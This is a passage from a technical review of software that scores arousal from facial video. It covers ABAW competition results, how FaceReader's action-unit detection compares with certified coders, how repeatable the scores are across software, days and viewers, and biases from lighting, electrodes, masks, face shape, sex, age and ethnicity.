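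The main test on video is the competition series Affective & Behavior Analysis in-the-Wild (ABAW), which uses recordings made outside the laboratory. Teams receive 356 labelled videos for training and 76 for validation. They submit predictions for 162 test videos, whose labels the organisers keep secret. No person appears in more than one set, so a network cannot do well by memorising faces.

The organisers' baseline for the eighth round, in 2025, was a network pre-trained on general photographs, which scored 0.20 for arousal and 0.24 for valence on the validation videos (ABAW, 2025). The best model in one entry, *Enhancing Facial Expression Recognition through Dual-Direction Attention Mixed Feature Networks and CLIP* (2025), averaged 0.479 over the two dimensions. The winning entry, *Interactive Multimodal Framework with Temporal Modeling for Emotion Recognition* (Yu, Wang and colleagues,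 2025), combined facial images with speech.

The winner of the tenth round, in 2026, scored 0.62 on the test videos, ahead of teams with 0.58, 0.53 and 0.52 and a baseline of 0.20. These official scores average valence and arousal, so a program could do well on one and badly on the other. The overall result in *OpenAHBU* (2026), an open-source toolkit for analysing facial behaviour, also averages the two. The winning team reports valence and arousal separately for the validation videos. Ryumina, Axyonov and colleagues (2026), in *Team RAS in 10th ABAW Competition*, tested the face, the voice and a description of behaviour, alone and in combination. For the description, a vision-language model analysed 16 frames from each video segment, using a prompt covering expression, posture, gestures and setting.

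| What the model analysed | Arousal CCC, validation | Valence CCC, validation | Average CCC, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Voice | 0.46 | 0.34 | – |
| Behaviour | 0.65 | 0.43 | – |
| Face and voice | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Face, voice and behaviour | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Only the score in the first row is based on the face alone. If its mean and spread matched those of the ratings exactly, a CCC of 0.65 would mean a correlation of .65, and the model would account for 42% of the variation in rated arousal. The gain from adding the voice suggests that the raters also responded to cues outside the face, which no facial arousal score can include.

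The face model's average fell from 0.62 on the validation videos to 0.54 on the test videos. Validation results tend to be too high because teams choose the settings that work best in validation, and the same caution applies to other results for arousal. The review lists validation scores of 0.604 for a 2023 model and up to 0.622 for models from 2024, and *HSEmotion Team at ABAW-10 Competition* (2026) gives 0.615 for a face-based model from the team that finished fourth. Progress from the face alone looks slow, from about 0.60 to 0.65 in three years, although the exact division of the videos has varied between rounds.

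These video models match the ratings better on arousal than on valence, the reverse of the 2024 result on AffectNet. Movement may explain the difference, since a person who talks fast and gestures looks activated whether the emotion is positive or negative, and a photograph shows little of this movement.

### What makes a face look aroused

It is hard to tell which facial movements a competition network relies on. Schneider, Brick and Dziobek (2020), in *Distance to the Neutral Face Predicts Arousal Ratings of Dynamic Facial Expressions*, tested two simple candidates: how far a face departs from its neutral shape and how fast it moves. They used 80 four-second clips in which 12 actors showed 21 kinds of emotion. Tracking software placed 68 landmarks on the face in every frame, and the researchers corrected for the position and size of the face. They then measured how far each landmark was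 from its place in the actor's neutral face (d₁ to d₆₈) and combined the results:

distance = √((d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆₈²) / 68)

To measure speed, the researchers made the same calculation between successive frames. They averaged both measures over each clip and compared the averages with ratings from 401 people without autism. About 11 people rated each clip, on a scale from 1 (very calm) to 101 (very aroused).

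Raters judged faces that moved further from neutral to be more aroused. Distance alone explained 12% of the variation in average ratings between clips (a correlation of about .34), and speed alone explained 7%. When the researchers included both measures in one model, it explained 13% and only distance remained significant (p = .027, compared with p = .34 for speed). The two measures correlated at .51, since a face that moves far in four seconds usually also moves fast, so the experiment cannot show whether speed affects ratings independently of distance.

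This result gives some support to fixed formulas such as FaceReader's, which treat more facial movement as more arousal. Schneider and colleagues also found that neither measure predicted ratings of valence, and they conclude that the measures are specific to arousal. Their test doesn't establish this, because it looked only for a straight-line relationship. A broad smile and a snarl are both far from neutral, so distance from neutral could measure how strongly pleasant or unpleasant a face looks and still show no straight-line relationship with valence.

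Human observers agreed with each other much better than this measure agreed with them. In the same study, 19 autistic people also rated the clips, about three per clip. The published results imply that the average ratings of the two groups had standard deviations of about 21.2 and 21.6 points across clips, and that the difference between them had a standard deviation of about 12.0. The correlation between the groups was therefore about

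(21.2² + 21.6² − 12.0²) / (2 × 21.2 × 21.6) = .84

Agreement would probably be lower for everyday video, because the researchers chose these clips to cover a wide range of emotions. Even so, the gap between .84 and .34 means that observers' shared impression of arousal depends on much more than the total displacement of the face. They may, for example, give more weight to some movements than to others.

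### Action units against certified coders

Certification in the Facial Action Coding System takes about 100 hours of training, and manually coding one minute of video can take up to two hours, according to Skiendziel, Rösch and Schultheiss (2019) in *Assessing the convergent validity between the automated emotion recognition software Noldus FaceReader*. They tested FaceReader 7 on 480 clips of 80 young adults who each posed six emotions. Two certified coders had scored a still image of the strongest moment in each clip. On 50 images that both coded, their agreement was .83, above the .70 required for certification.

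Skiendziel and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines precision, the share of the software's detections that the coders confirmed, with recall, the share of the coders' detections that the software also found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

FaceReader scored above 0.70 for 11 of its 20 action units (AUs 1, 2, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9, 10, 12, 17 and 25) and between 0.60 and 0.70 for AUs 24, 26 and 27. The other six did poorly.

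| Action unit | Clips where coders saw it | Clips where FaceReader detected it | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU 14, dimpled cheek | 21 | 31 | 0.11 |
| AU 15, lowered lip corners | 38 | 99 | 0.48 |
| AU 18, puckered lips | 9 | 38 | 0.19 |
| AU 20, stretched lips | 26 | 66 | 0.40 |
| AU 23, tightened lips | 36 | 151 | 0.42 |
| AU 43, closed eyes | 1 | 355 | 0.00 |

The comparison was partly unfair to the software. The coders saw one frame, but the researchers took FaceReader's highest value for each action unit from the whole clip, so a correct detection at another moment counted as an error. This probably explains the result for closed eyes, since most people blink at least once in a few seconds.

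Blinking cannot explain the weak results for the lips, though, and all six weak units are inputs to FaceReader's current arousal rule. Version 7, which was tested here, averaged the five highest corrected values, and Noldus's rule for version 10 averages the three highest values. Under either rule, a false detection can raise the score, while a missed weak movement often makes no difference. Tightened lips (AU 23) are a particular concern because, in the angry faces, FaceReader's highest value for them averaged 0.74 on its scale from 0 to 1, although the coders' average was only 1.39 out of 5.

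Detecting a movement is also easier than grading its strength, and the arousal rule depends on strength. In fearful faces, FaceReader's intensities for the inner brow raise (AU 1) correlated at .70 with the coders' grades. For lowered brows (AU 4) in angry faces, the correlation was only .30. For the lip-corner pull (AU 12) in happy faces, it was .08, but nearly everyone smiled strongly, so there was little variation to detect.

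Noldus has changed the software since version 7, so these figures indicate likely weak points but don't measure the current version's accuracy. Newer tests of other programs show that action units remain hard to detect. SeetaPsych averaged an F1 of 0.59 on 20 people whom Zeng and colleagues held out from the EB+ dataset. In the 2026 ABAW competition, the best team averaged 0.51 for 12 action units in Aff-Wild2 and the runner-up 0.49, compared with a baseline of 0.365.

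The F1 scores that Skiendziel and colleagues found for FaceReader 7 average 0.73 across the same 12 units. The older program was not necessarily better, because it analysed posed faces in good light and only had to detect each movement somewhere in a clip, while the ABAW competition requires a decision for every frame of ordinary video. The competition's scores also don't purely measure agreement with human coders, because the organisers combined manual and automatic methods to label the action units.

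### Posed and spontaneous expressions

Skiendziel and colleagues tested FaceReader on clips of people who had practised their expressions in front of a mirror. They copied reference photographs, received feedback from an experimenter and repeated each expression until it matched well enough. FaceReader identified the intended emotion in 79% of clips, ranging from 100% for happiness to 51% for fear, which it often labelled as surprise.

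Less polished expressions are harder to recognise. *FaceReader programmi täpsus inimemotsioonide tuvastamisel näoilmetest* (Holzmann, 2026), a student paper from the University of Tartu, tested the accuracy of FaceReader 9.1 with 108 volunteers. The volunteers copied photographs of faces, acted out emotion words, and exaggerated or hid their reactions to emotional pictures. In every condition, FaceReader recognised happiness in at most 65% of clips, sadness in at most 7% and fear in at most 3%. Skiendziel and colleagues used an older version, so the difference in accuracy probably comes from the faces.

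Holzmann also quotes a 2020 comparison by Dupré and colleagues, who tested FaceReader on posed and spontaneous expressions. Average accuracy over six emotions dropped from 68% on posed faces to 37% on spontaneous ones. Accuracy fell from 96% to 80% for happiness, from 36% to 15% for fear, and from 84% to 11% for surprise, the largest drop.

These results are for emotion categories, so they do not directly measure errors in arousal. Mistaking fear for surprise makes little difference to arousal, and FaceReader does not use the categories to calculate it. But the software recognises posed surprise from raised brows, wide eyes and a dropped jaw, which all count towards the arousal score. If these movements are fainter in spontaneous surprise, a real shock will produce a lower score than an acted one.

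Posed expressions may also have different timing. Schneider and colleagues cite earlier research in which the size of the movement was closely related to its duration in spontaneous smiles (R² = .69) but hardly at all in posed ones (R² = .09). A network that learned the timing of expressions from actors could therefore misjudge ordinary people. The ABAW results are a better guide to performance on everyday video than the high figures from posed photographs, although the people in YouTube videos often know they are on camera.

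### Perceived arousal as a target

Software that matched the raters perfectly would also reproduce their mistakes, such as judging a man calm because his face stays still during a frightening film. A high concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) with observers' ratings is evidence that the software measures arousal as observers perceive it. It doesn't show how well the software's scores would match a person's own report or skin conductance.

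Some users need to measure perceived arousal. A lecturer rehearsing a talk wants to know whether she will look animated to her audience, whatever her heart rate. Researchers who study how excitement spreads through a group need to measure what the members could see in one another's faces. They might now pay several people to rate every recording, but software that agreed with those raters could rate far more video.

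Perceived arousal also has an advantage as a standard for testing software, because researchers can show the same recording to new raters, check whether they agree and reduce the error by adding more raters. Only the person being recorded can report felt arousal, and Russell's estimate of .32 for the reliability of a one-item rating suggests that such reports are not very consistent.

However, ratings of how aroused a face looks depend on the rater. In the experiment by Schneider and colleagues, the autistic raters scored the same clips about 4 points lower on the 101-point scale than the other raters did. Another 41 people who reported an autism diagnosis also gave lower ratings, by a similar amount. The difference is small, but it shows that a perceived arousal score is always relative to a group of observers, which for a network trained on Aff-Wild2 is four experts. A company that sells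 such a score to lecturers should check it against ratings from students, who may see an animated face differently.

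## Tests of repeatability: when does the measurement give the same result again?

A facial arousal score can match human ratings well and still change without good reason when a researcher repeats the measurement. The researcher might analyse the same video twice, run it through different software, film the same person on another day, or show the same film to different people. Any difference between scores for the same video comes from the software, but on another day or with another viewer the reaction itself may change, so a different score may be correct. Researchers have tested all four kinds of repetition, though mostly with emotion labels or measures of facial expressiveness rather than arousal scores.

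### The same video analysed twice

Analysing the same file twice should give identical numbers, but scores can vary with how people use the software. FaceReader analyses fewer frames in live use, so scores from a live session can differ from those it later calculates from the recording. The starting point of the analysis also matters if the software compares a face with its own recent expressions. Noldus says that continuous calibration adjusts FaceReader's results to a running average of the participant's expression during the session. The arousal rule in version 7 used the past 60 seconds in a similar way. A ten-second reaction could therefore get a different score if a researcher cuts it into its own file before analysis instead of analysing the whole recording.

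*Test–Retest Reliability in Automated Emotional Facial Expression Analysis* examines how consistent FaceReader 8.0 is, and whether any inconsistency would alter comparisons between groups or emotions, using data from two matched groups of kindergarten-age children, one typically developing and one with autism. *Overconfident, but angry at least* reports that version 8.0 was more consistent on retest than human coders. Human coders are an undemanding standard, since they may well grade the same clip slightly differently the second time. Anyone who owns the software can run a stricter check by analysing a few files twice and subtracting the results.

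### The same face in different software

The best-known comparison of programs is *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers* (Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues, 2020), which tested eight products, including FaceReader 7 and an early version of AFFDEX, on 937 short videos. About half of the videos showed posed emotions and half showed people reacting to film and television scenes. For each video, the researchers counted the emotion that a program scored highest overall as its answer. The programs chose the intended emotion in 48% to 62% of videos, compared with 72% for 14 human observers.

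Dupré and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.47 among the programs and 0.58 among the observers. If the six emotions were equally common, 0.47 would mean that two randomly chosen programs gave the same label to about 56% of the videos. Choosing one label for a whole video is also a fairly easy test. A continuous curve depends on when a smile began and how strong it was, and two programs can disagree about both even when they agree that the clip shows happiness.

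*Facial obstructions and baseline correction shape affective computing's detection of emotion–behavior relationships* (Shepelenko, Kosonogov and Shestakova, 2026) reviews this comparison and later ones and concludes that the programs are not directly interchangeable, pointing to differences in their training data and in the action units they detect. The sets of action units vary a lot. Of the five academic toolkits compared in *OpenAHBU*, OpenFace 2.0 estimates the intensity of 17 action units, while another detects only whether each of eight is present.

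Missing action units would change an arousal score even if two programs used the same formula. The smaller set lacks AU 15, the lowered lip corners. The sad face in the earlier table scored 0.70 without AU 43. A program that could not detect AU 15 but graded the other two movements identically would give it (0.7 + 0.6 + 0) / 3 = 0.43. A broad smile's score would not drop this way, because the smaller set includes all three of its movements. Switching programs can therefore change which of two faces gets the higher arousal score, and no rescaling of the scores would correct that.

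Old results can also become impossible to reproduce when software is no longer available. Emotient's Facet was the most accurate program in the 2020 comparison, but Apple had bought the company and new customers could no longer get the software. *Py-Feat*, a paper on an open-source toolbox, lists other once-free packages that researchers lost when companies bought or commercialised them. Upgrades are a milder problem. Noldus states that FaceReader 10 uses new methods, and a laboratory can check how much the upgrade changes its old scores only if it kept the videos.

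### The same person on another day

Kavanagh, Whitehouse and Waller (2024), in *Being facially expressive is socially advantageous*, used automated coding to measure how much people moved their faces in video calls. Their larger study covered 1,315 people in the United States who talked in pairs. The researchers analysed the first five minutes of each call and calculated two expressivity scores. The first reflected how often facial movements occurred, how long they lasted and how much they were combined, and the second reflected how varied they were.

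For 640 people with more than one call, expressivity in one call correlated with the average of their other calls at .74 for the first score and .59 for variety. For 115 people whose first and last calls were at least four months apart, those two calls correlated at .55 and .36. Most of the drop is probably due to comparing single calls rather than to the passage of time, because an average over several calls contains less noise than a single call and so gives higher correlations. In the same data, differences between people accounted for 58% and 32% of the variation in the two scores. This implies correlations of roughly .58 and .32 between any two calls by the same person, almost the same as those found after four months.

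How much a person's face moves is therefore a fairly stable habit, so a formula that counts movement will tend to give an animated talker a high score on both days, however calm they are. A high correlation between days could simply mean that the scores reflect how expressive people are, while a low one could reflect real changes in arousal. A more informative test would keep arousal as constant as possible, for example by filming people on several days as they rest in front of a blank screen.

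Facial EMG, which records the muscles directly, is also unstable between days. *Test-retest reliability of high-resolution surface electromyographic activities of facial muscles* (Trentzsch, Mueller and colleagues, 2023) recorded healthy adults making facial expressions. Mean intraclass correlations, on which 1 is perfect agreement, ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 within a session but from 0.095 to 0.730 between days. Some of this drop may come from reattaching the electrodes in slightly different places, which is not a problem for video.

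In *Reliability of surface facial electromyography*, Hess, Arslan and colleagues studied reactions to pictures and the mimicry of other people's expressions. They found low test-retest reliability for difference scores (one measurement minus another), partly because subtraction removes whatever the two measurements have in common, including the person's stable level, but keeps the random error of both. If two equally variable measurements each have a reliability of .80, correlate at .70 and have independent errors, the difference between them has a reliability of only (.80 − .70) / (1 − .70) = .33. Baseline correction, which subtracts the value recorded just before a stimulus, can make a facial arousal score less reliable in the same way.

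### The same film shown to different people

When many people watch the same film, researchers can calculate the inter-subject correlation, which measures how similarly a signal rises and falls in different viewers. Some researchers correlate every pair of viewers, and others correlate each viewer with the average of the rest. The two results are not comparable, because an average contains less noise and so gives higher correlations. If every pair among 50 viewers correlates at .06, each viewer will correlate at about .21 with the average of the other 49.

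Viewers' facial expressions have little in common over a long programme. Cheong, Molani and colleagues (2023), in *Synchronized affect in shared experiences strengthens social connection*, filmed 86 people as they watched four episodes of a television drama, either alone or next to another participant. Between pairs of people who watched alone, the correlation during the first episode was .06 for both expressions of joy and skin conductance. Between people who sat together, it was .23 for joy and .11 for skin conductance. The lone viewers provide a cleaner test of repeatability, because people who sit together can react to each other as well as to the screen. Smiles were indeed less synchronised between randomly matched people who had sat with different partners than between the real pairs.

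Shared expressions also tend to come in bursts. *Inter-subject correlation of audience facial expressions predicts audience engagement during theatrical performances* (Oakes, Peschel and Barraclough, 2024) used FaceReader on 193 people at 16 performances. The inter-subject correlation for happy expressions averaged .07 but peaked at .42. It was less than half as high for neutral expressions and less than a quarter for sad ones. A facial-expression curve may therefore be repeatable during a big laugh but close to random for minutes afterwards.

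### Averages per clip and curves within a clip

*Channel-Specific Stimulus Sensitivity, Reliability, and Complementarity of Multimodal Wearable Sensing* (Del-Valle-Soto, Corona and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment from October 2026 in which 50 students watched 20 influencer videos lasting between 5.6 and 19.3 seconds. Each student saw every clip once, in random order, for a total of 1,000 viewings. The experiment compared three measures taken from the same viewers and clips: facial expressions, which AFFDEX 2.0 analysed from webcam video; skin conductance, recorded by electrodes on one hand; and pupil size, measured by an eye tracker. The main facial measure was engagement, which reflects how active the face is and is not an arousal score.

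The researchers first divided the variation in each measure into three parts:

score = overall average + effect of the viewer + effect of the clip + remainder

Differences between viewers accounted for 50.5% of the variation in facial engagement and differences between clips for 10.2%, while neither explained the remaining 39.4%. Differences between clips accounted for only 1.0% of the variation in the number of skin conductance responses per minute. For pulse rate averaged over ten seconds, 93.5% of the variation came from differences between viewers and only 0.1% from differences between clips.

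To compare clips, Del-Valle-Soto and colleagues subtracted each viewer's own average, which removes the differences between viewers. For engagement, the clip then accounts for 10.2 / (10.2 + 39.4) = .21 of what remains, and this is the reliability of a ranking of the clips by one viewer. The formula used earlier for averages of several raters, known as the Spearman–Brown formula, also predicts how this reliability improves with more viewers. If r is the reliability for one viewer, then for k viewers

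reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = .21 and k = 50, this gives .93. The researchers also estimated reliability directly by randomly splitting the viewers into two halves 1,000 times and correlating the halves' averages for the 20 clips. The median correlation was .89, which implies .94 for all 50 viewers. They calculate that 12 viewers would be enough to reach .80, a common threshold for a usable measure, while the rate of skin conductance responses would need 180 viewers.

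They then tested whether the signals followed the same course within each clip. They averaged each signal over one-second steps and standardised each viewer's curve, leaving only its rises and falls. They joined the average curves for the 20 clips end to end and again compared random halves of the panel. The table shows the reliabilities for 50 viewers.

| Signal | Average per clip | Course within clips | Course within clips, after removing the shape common to all clips |
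|---|---|---|---|
| Facial engagement | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Facial valence | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Skin conductance | 0.51 (responses per minute) | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Pupil diameter | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pulse rate | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.21 |

Facial engagement thus gave reliable averages but much less reliable curves, and the reverse was true of skin conductance. Skin conductance responds over several seconds, so a short clip leaves time for few separate responses, but its level rose and fell slowly in a similar way across viewers. The median correlation between each viewer's curve and the average of the others was .53 for skin conductance and .08 for facial engagement. To test whether such values could arise by chance, the researchers shifted each curve in time by a random amount, which keeps its shape but breaks its alignment with the clip. Agreement between viewers exceeded chance in 18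 of the 20 clips for skin conductance and in six for facial engagement.

In 44% of viewings, the face moved so little that facial engagement stayed at the bottom of the software's scale for the whole clip. Thirteen of the 50 students did not reach AFFDEX's default threshold for any emotion in any frame, and 98% of the frames that did reach it showed joy. The averages were reliable because a minority of expressive viewers smiled at the same clips. A market researcher could use them to find which of 20 videos makes people smile, but they are not evidence that the software can rank videos by arousal. Engagement and valence also correlated at .55 across viewings, so a large part of what engagement measured was probably amusement.

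The figure of 0.69 overstates the facial measure's reliability with 50 recruited viewers, because the researchers left out viewings in which engagement was flat. On average, only about 28 of the 50 viewers of a clip remained. The correlation between halves was 0.38, which implies a reliability of 0.55 for those 28 viewers. The 0.69 is a projection to 50 viewers whose engagement varies, and a researcher would have to recruit about 90 people to get that many.

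Part of the 0.88 reliability for skin conductance came from a signal shape that appeared in every clip, most plausibly a reaction to the start of a new video. Without this shape, the reliability fell to 0.55, the same as for the face when the flat viewings are included. Skin conductance was clearly better than the face at showing that a clip had begun, but not at following what was particular to each clip.

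Pupil size was the most repeatable measure on both tests, but this may be due to screen brightness, which Del-Valle-Soto and colleagues did not record. They therefore treat the result as evidence that the pupil responds quickly, not as a measure of arousal. The average curves for pupil size and skin conductance tended to move in opposite directions (a correlation of −.36), which would be strange if both mainly followed arousal. Facial engagement did not correlate significantly with either, although unreliable curves correlate weakly even when the underlying states agree.

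### From 50 viewers to one

A teacher or a safety system that follows one face cannot average over 50 people. Rearranging the Spearman–Brown formula gives the value for one viewer from the reliability R for k viewers:

r = R / (k − (k − 1) × R)

The reliability of a single viewer's curve is .69 / (50 − 49 × .69) = .04 for facial engagement, .88 / (50 − 49 × .88) = .13 for skin conductance, and .21 for the pupil. One viewer's facial curve is therefore a very poor guide to how an audience reacts from second to second.

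One viewer's facial curve may still be a good guide to that viewer. The formula counts everything that viewers do not share as error, including their real personal reactions. If one person laughs at the first joke and another at the second, the software may record both laughs perfectly, yet their curves will disagree. Suppose 4% of the variation in facial curves is common to all viewers, 66% reflects personal reactions and 30% is measurement error. The formula gives .04, but the reliability of one person's recording is .70. If personal reactions make up only 6% and error 90%, the formula still gives .04, but the recording's reliability is .10. The experiment cannot distinguish between these cases because each student saw each clip only once.

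Showing the clips again would only partly test repeatability, because reactions fade. Even with new clips, facial engagement and the rate of skin conductance responses both declined as the session went on. Filming one face with two cameras at the same time avoids this problem because both record the same reaction, so any difference between the two curves is error. The comparison would still miss errors that affect both recordings equally, such as the bias from heavy brows.

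## Sources of error and bias between individuals

Researchers look for errors that repeated measurements miss by varying something unrelated to arousal, such as the lighting or the objects on a face, or by comparing people who differ in sex, age or health. Many of these tests measure emotion categories or valence, so their results may not apply to the facial arousal score.

A simple model separates two kinds of error:

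score = arousal visible in the face + shift for this person + random error

Averaging over many frames reduces random error but not a constant shift. If the random error has a standard deviation of 0.10, the average of 100 independent frames is typically off by about 0.01, but a brow shape that adds 0.10 to every frame still adds 0.10 to the average. A constant shift matters mainly when a researcher compares people or a safety system applies the same threshold to every driver.

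Some causes also change the scale, so that the same reaction moves one person's score more than another's.

| Cause | Random error | Consistent shift or change of scale |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Jitter from poor light or low resolution | Camera above or below the face, light from one side |
| Covered face | Passing hands and cups, reflections in glasses | Masks, thick frames, heavy beards and electrodes |
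| Other facial activity | Single syllables and chewing movements | Higher average in people who talk or eat more |
| Resting face | Little | Shape of the brows, eyes and lips, make-up |
| Expressiveness | None, because the movement is real | Larger changes in expressive people at the same felt arousal |

### Light, angle and image quality

Noldus' *Questions & answers FaceReader Masterclass* (2026) recommends soft light from the front, because ceiling lamps cast shadows under the brows and nose. The strength and colour of the light matter less. Poor lighting adds random error if it changes during a recording, but it biases comparisons between groups if one group always sits beside the window.

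According to Noldus, FaceReader also rates faces as slightly angrier when the camera is above the screen and slightly more surprised when it is below, because people tend to tilt their heads when they show these emotions. The guidance doesn't mention arousal, but the arousal score will also rise if the tilt makes the software detect lowered or raised brows.

Small variations in recording conditions within a laboratory may cause little error. Shepelenko and colleagues describe a 2019 test in which Beringer and colleagues varied the horizontal angle of the head, its distance, the brightness and the resolution of standard recordings. The program FACET recognised emotions and action units consistently, and only resolution had a significant effect. The test did not include an arousal score.

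*Reference Manual FaceReader Version 9* (Loijens, Krips and colleagues, 2023) sets a minimum resolution of 640 by 480 pixels. The software shrinks anything larger than 1280 by 1280, so a sharper camera brings no benefit beyond that. How much of the picture the face fills still matters, because a face that takes up a tenth of the width of a 1280-pixel image is only 128 pixels wide.

Video compression tends to remove fine detail, which could hide a wrinkled nose or a dimpled cheek. Noldus gives no accuracy figures for FaceReader at different levels of compression. In remote studies, the amount of compression can depend on a participant's internet connection, so people with slow connections could get consistently different scores.

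Analysing only every sixth frame of a long recording should leave the average score about the same, but will often miss the peak. Comparing people's peak scores would therefore tend to make those filmed at a lower frame rate seem less aroused.

Results from Loijens and colleagues give some idea of the combined effect of these problems. FaceReader 9 detected action units with an F1 score of about 0.77 on two sets of standardised posed expressions, but 0.57 on roughly 4,000 more realistic and difficult images, which included spontaneous expressions. The comparison doesn't separate the effects of bad recording conditions from those of faint expressions.

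### Electrodes, masks and glasses

Shepelenko and colleagues tested the effect of covering part of the face. Their 88 participants looked at 32 pictures of dogs, some ill or injured, for six seconds each, and after each picture decided how much of their payment to donate. A webcam filmed everyone for analysis with FaceReader 8.0. Forty-three participants wore facial EMG electrodes above the brow and on the cheek, held on with tape that covered 10 to 12 square centimetres of skin. The other 45 had nothing attached to their faces. Everyone later saw the pictures again and rated how they felt.

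The two groups reported equivalent felt arousal, but the facial arousal score was much lower in the group with electrodes (d = −2.05, where 0.8 is usually called large). The researchers had subtracted the score recorded in the second before each picture, so a constant shift would mostly have cancelled out. More probably, the tape hid some of the movements the pictures provoked, so the score rose less.

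Shepelenko and colleagues calculated this effect size by averaging each group's scores for every picture and comparing the two sets of 32 averages. Averaging removes most of the variation between people, which makes d much larger than it would be for individuals. The significance test also treats the pictures, rather than the people, as the sample. If the group without electrodes happened to include livelier people, they would score higher on nearly every picture, and the result would look just as convincing even if the electrodes had no effect.

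The groups differed in other ways too. FaceReader analysed five frames per second in the electrode group and ten in the other group. The four people with glasses and the two with short beards were all in the electrode group. None of these differences seems large enough to explain the result, but only an experiment that filmed the same people with and without electrodes could isolate the electrodes' effect. Shepelenko and colleagues avoided that design because reactions fade when people see the same pictures twice.

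Across the pictures, FaceReader's arousal score did not correlate significantly with felt arousal, either in people with electrodes on their faces or in people without them. Its valence score correlated more strongly with self-ratings in people without electrodes (.87, compared with .46 in people with them). The valence scores of people without electrodes also followed the electrical activity of the frowning muscle more closely (−.83, compared with −.48).

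Facial electrodes can also make the software detect expressions that aren't there. In an earlier experiment that Shepelenko and colleagues summarise, AFFDEX more often mistook posed neutral faces for negative ones when people wore electrodes. Studies that record facial EMG and video at the same time therefore bias the comparison against video. Skin-conductance electrodes on the hand avoid this problem as long as the hand stays away from the face.

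Loijens and colleagues warn that thick, dark glasses frames can reduce FaceReader 9's performance significantly, and suggest keeping rimless reading glasses in the laboratory. They also list hats, hair over the forehead and very heavy facial hair as obstacles. Noldus, however, describes FaceReader 10 as quite tolerant of partly covered faces, because it uses whatever parts are visible.

This tolerance keeps the software running, but it can't restore hidden movement. Suppose a person smiles behind a surgical mask, with the lip corners at 0.8, the lips parted at 0.7 and the cheeks raised at 0.6. If FaceReader detects only the cheek movement and counts the hidden movements as zero, the arousal score, ignoring closed eyes (AU 43), falls from 0.70 to 0.20. The score for a frown with wide eyes would fall much less, so masks would lower scores more for people who smile than for people who frown.

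### When a relaxed face looks active

Software scores some faces as expressive even at rest. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, filmed 158 Korean adults as they watched video clips and analysed the recordings with iMotions software. They excluded three people who looked drowsy or often covered their faces, and seven more whose action units averaged above 30 on a scale from 0 to 100 over the whole recording.

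When the researchers checked the high values by eye, they found several causes unrelated to emotion. The software registered eyebrow shape or make-up as raised inner brows, which it scored as sadness. It registered naturally large eyes as widened eyes, which counted towards fear, and the resting shape of some people's lips as a raised upper lip, which counted towards disgust.

The seven excluded participants, about 4% of the total, are probably the most extreme cases of a wider problem. Someone with an average of 25 would have stayed in the study, even though part of that value could also come from the shape of the face. Excluding people also limits the conclusions to faces that the software reads reasonably well, and a company that analyses customers or drivers can't leave out people with prominent brows.

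Choi and colleagues did not calculate a facial arousal score, but all three misread movements (AUs 1, 5 and 10) are inputs to FaceReader's arousal rule. If FaceReader made the same mistakes and scored each movement at 0.3, a relaxed person would have an arousal score of 0.30, again ignoring AU 43. AFFDEX engagement would be less affected, because the published list of its inputs includes raised inner brows but not widened eyes or a raised upper lip.

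### Sex, age and ethnicity

The other 148 people in this study watched clips meant to provoke joy, anxiety or sadness, as well as neutral ones. Their facial scores concern valence. The positive score was the software's value for joy, and the negative score was the highest of its values for sadness, fear and disgust. Arousal came only from self-ratings. Choi and colleagues compared 75 men with 73 women:

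| Clips | Facial expression | Rating of the intended emotion | Felt arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | Stronger positive expressions in women | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Anxiety | Stronger negative expressions in women | Higher in women | Higher in women |
| Sadness | No significant difference | Higher in women | Higher in women |

If a researcher treated the strength of these expressions as a measure of arousal, women would seem more aroused than men by the joyful clips, although their ratings of felt arousal were similar (a median of 6.0 on the nine-point scale, compared with 5.9 for men). With the sad clips, the researcher would miss a difference between the arousal that women and men reported. Subtracting a fixed amount from every woman's score could not correct both errors.

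It is also unclear how much of the difference in joy came from the software. Women may have smiled more, as earlier studies with human observers suggest, but the software could also score the same smile higher on a woman's face, for example because of make-up. Choi and colleagues compared the software with one human rater on 94 still images and found close agreement for joy (.94) and moderate agreement for other expressions (around .70). They did not calculate agreement separately for men and women, so these figures can't show whether the software scores women's smiles higher.

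The link between expressions and feelings may differ by sex as well. During the anxious clips, self-reported fear or anxiety correlated with the strength of negative expressions at .31 in men and .11 in women, and only the correlation in men was significant. But with about 75 people in each group, a gap of this size could easily arise by chance, so it is weak evidence that expressions reflect fear more closely in men than in women.

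One comparison, in *Moderation Effect of Emotional Expressivity on the Associations Between Schizotypal Traits*, did use FaceReader's arousal score. Men scored higher than women while recalling negative events from their own lives (p = .006). When the same people recalled positive events, the men scored lower on happiness and valence. The direction of a sex difference thus depends on the task, and it is unclear from the arousal result whether the men felt more aroused or just moved their faces more.

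Age could bias the score in a similar way. Choi and colleagues cite earlier findings that older adults use more facial muscles overall than younger adults when they express emotion. A formula that counts movement would then give older people higher scores for the same felt arousal. Choi and colleagues statistically removed the average effect of age before they compared men and women, so their results don't show how large that effect was. FaceReader once had separate models for children and elderly people, but Loijens and colleagues write that the new face-modelling method in version 9 made them obsolete.

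The figures on ethnicity from Noldus, which makes FaceReader, measure how accurately the software classifies emotions. Its model for East Asian faces was correct for 93% of 268 images from a Taiwanese collection, compared with 91% for the general model, a difference of about five images. Loijens and colleagues report a larger advantage, about 10% on average, on an internal set of 1,200 East Asian faces. Neither comparison tested whether East Asian people get the right arousal score, or the same score as other people in the same state.

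If a researcher with a mixed sample uses the East Asian model for some participants and the general model for the rest, any difference in arousal scores between the two groups could come from the models. Analysing every participant with both models would show how much the choice of model affects the scores.

Noldus acknowledges in its guidance that FaceReader's estimates of heart rate from video have larger errors in people with darker skin, because the camera picks up a weaker signal. The arousal score doesn't use heart rate, but the guidance gives no error figures by skin tone for action units or arousal.

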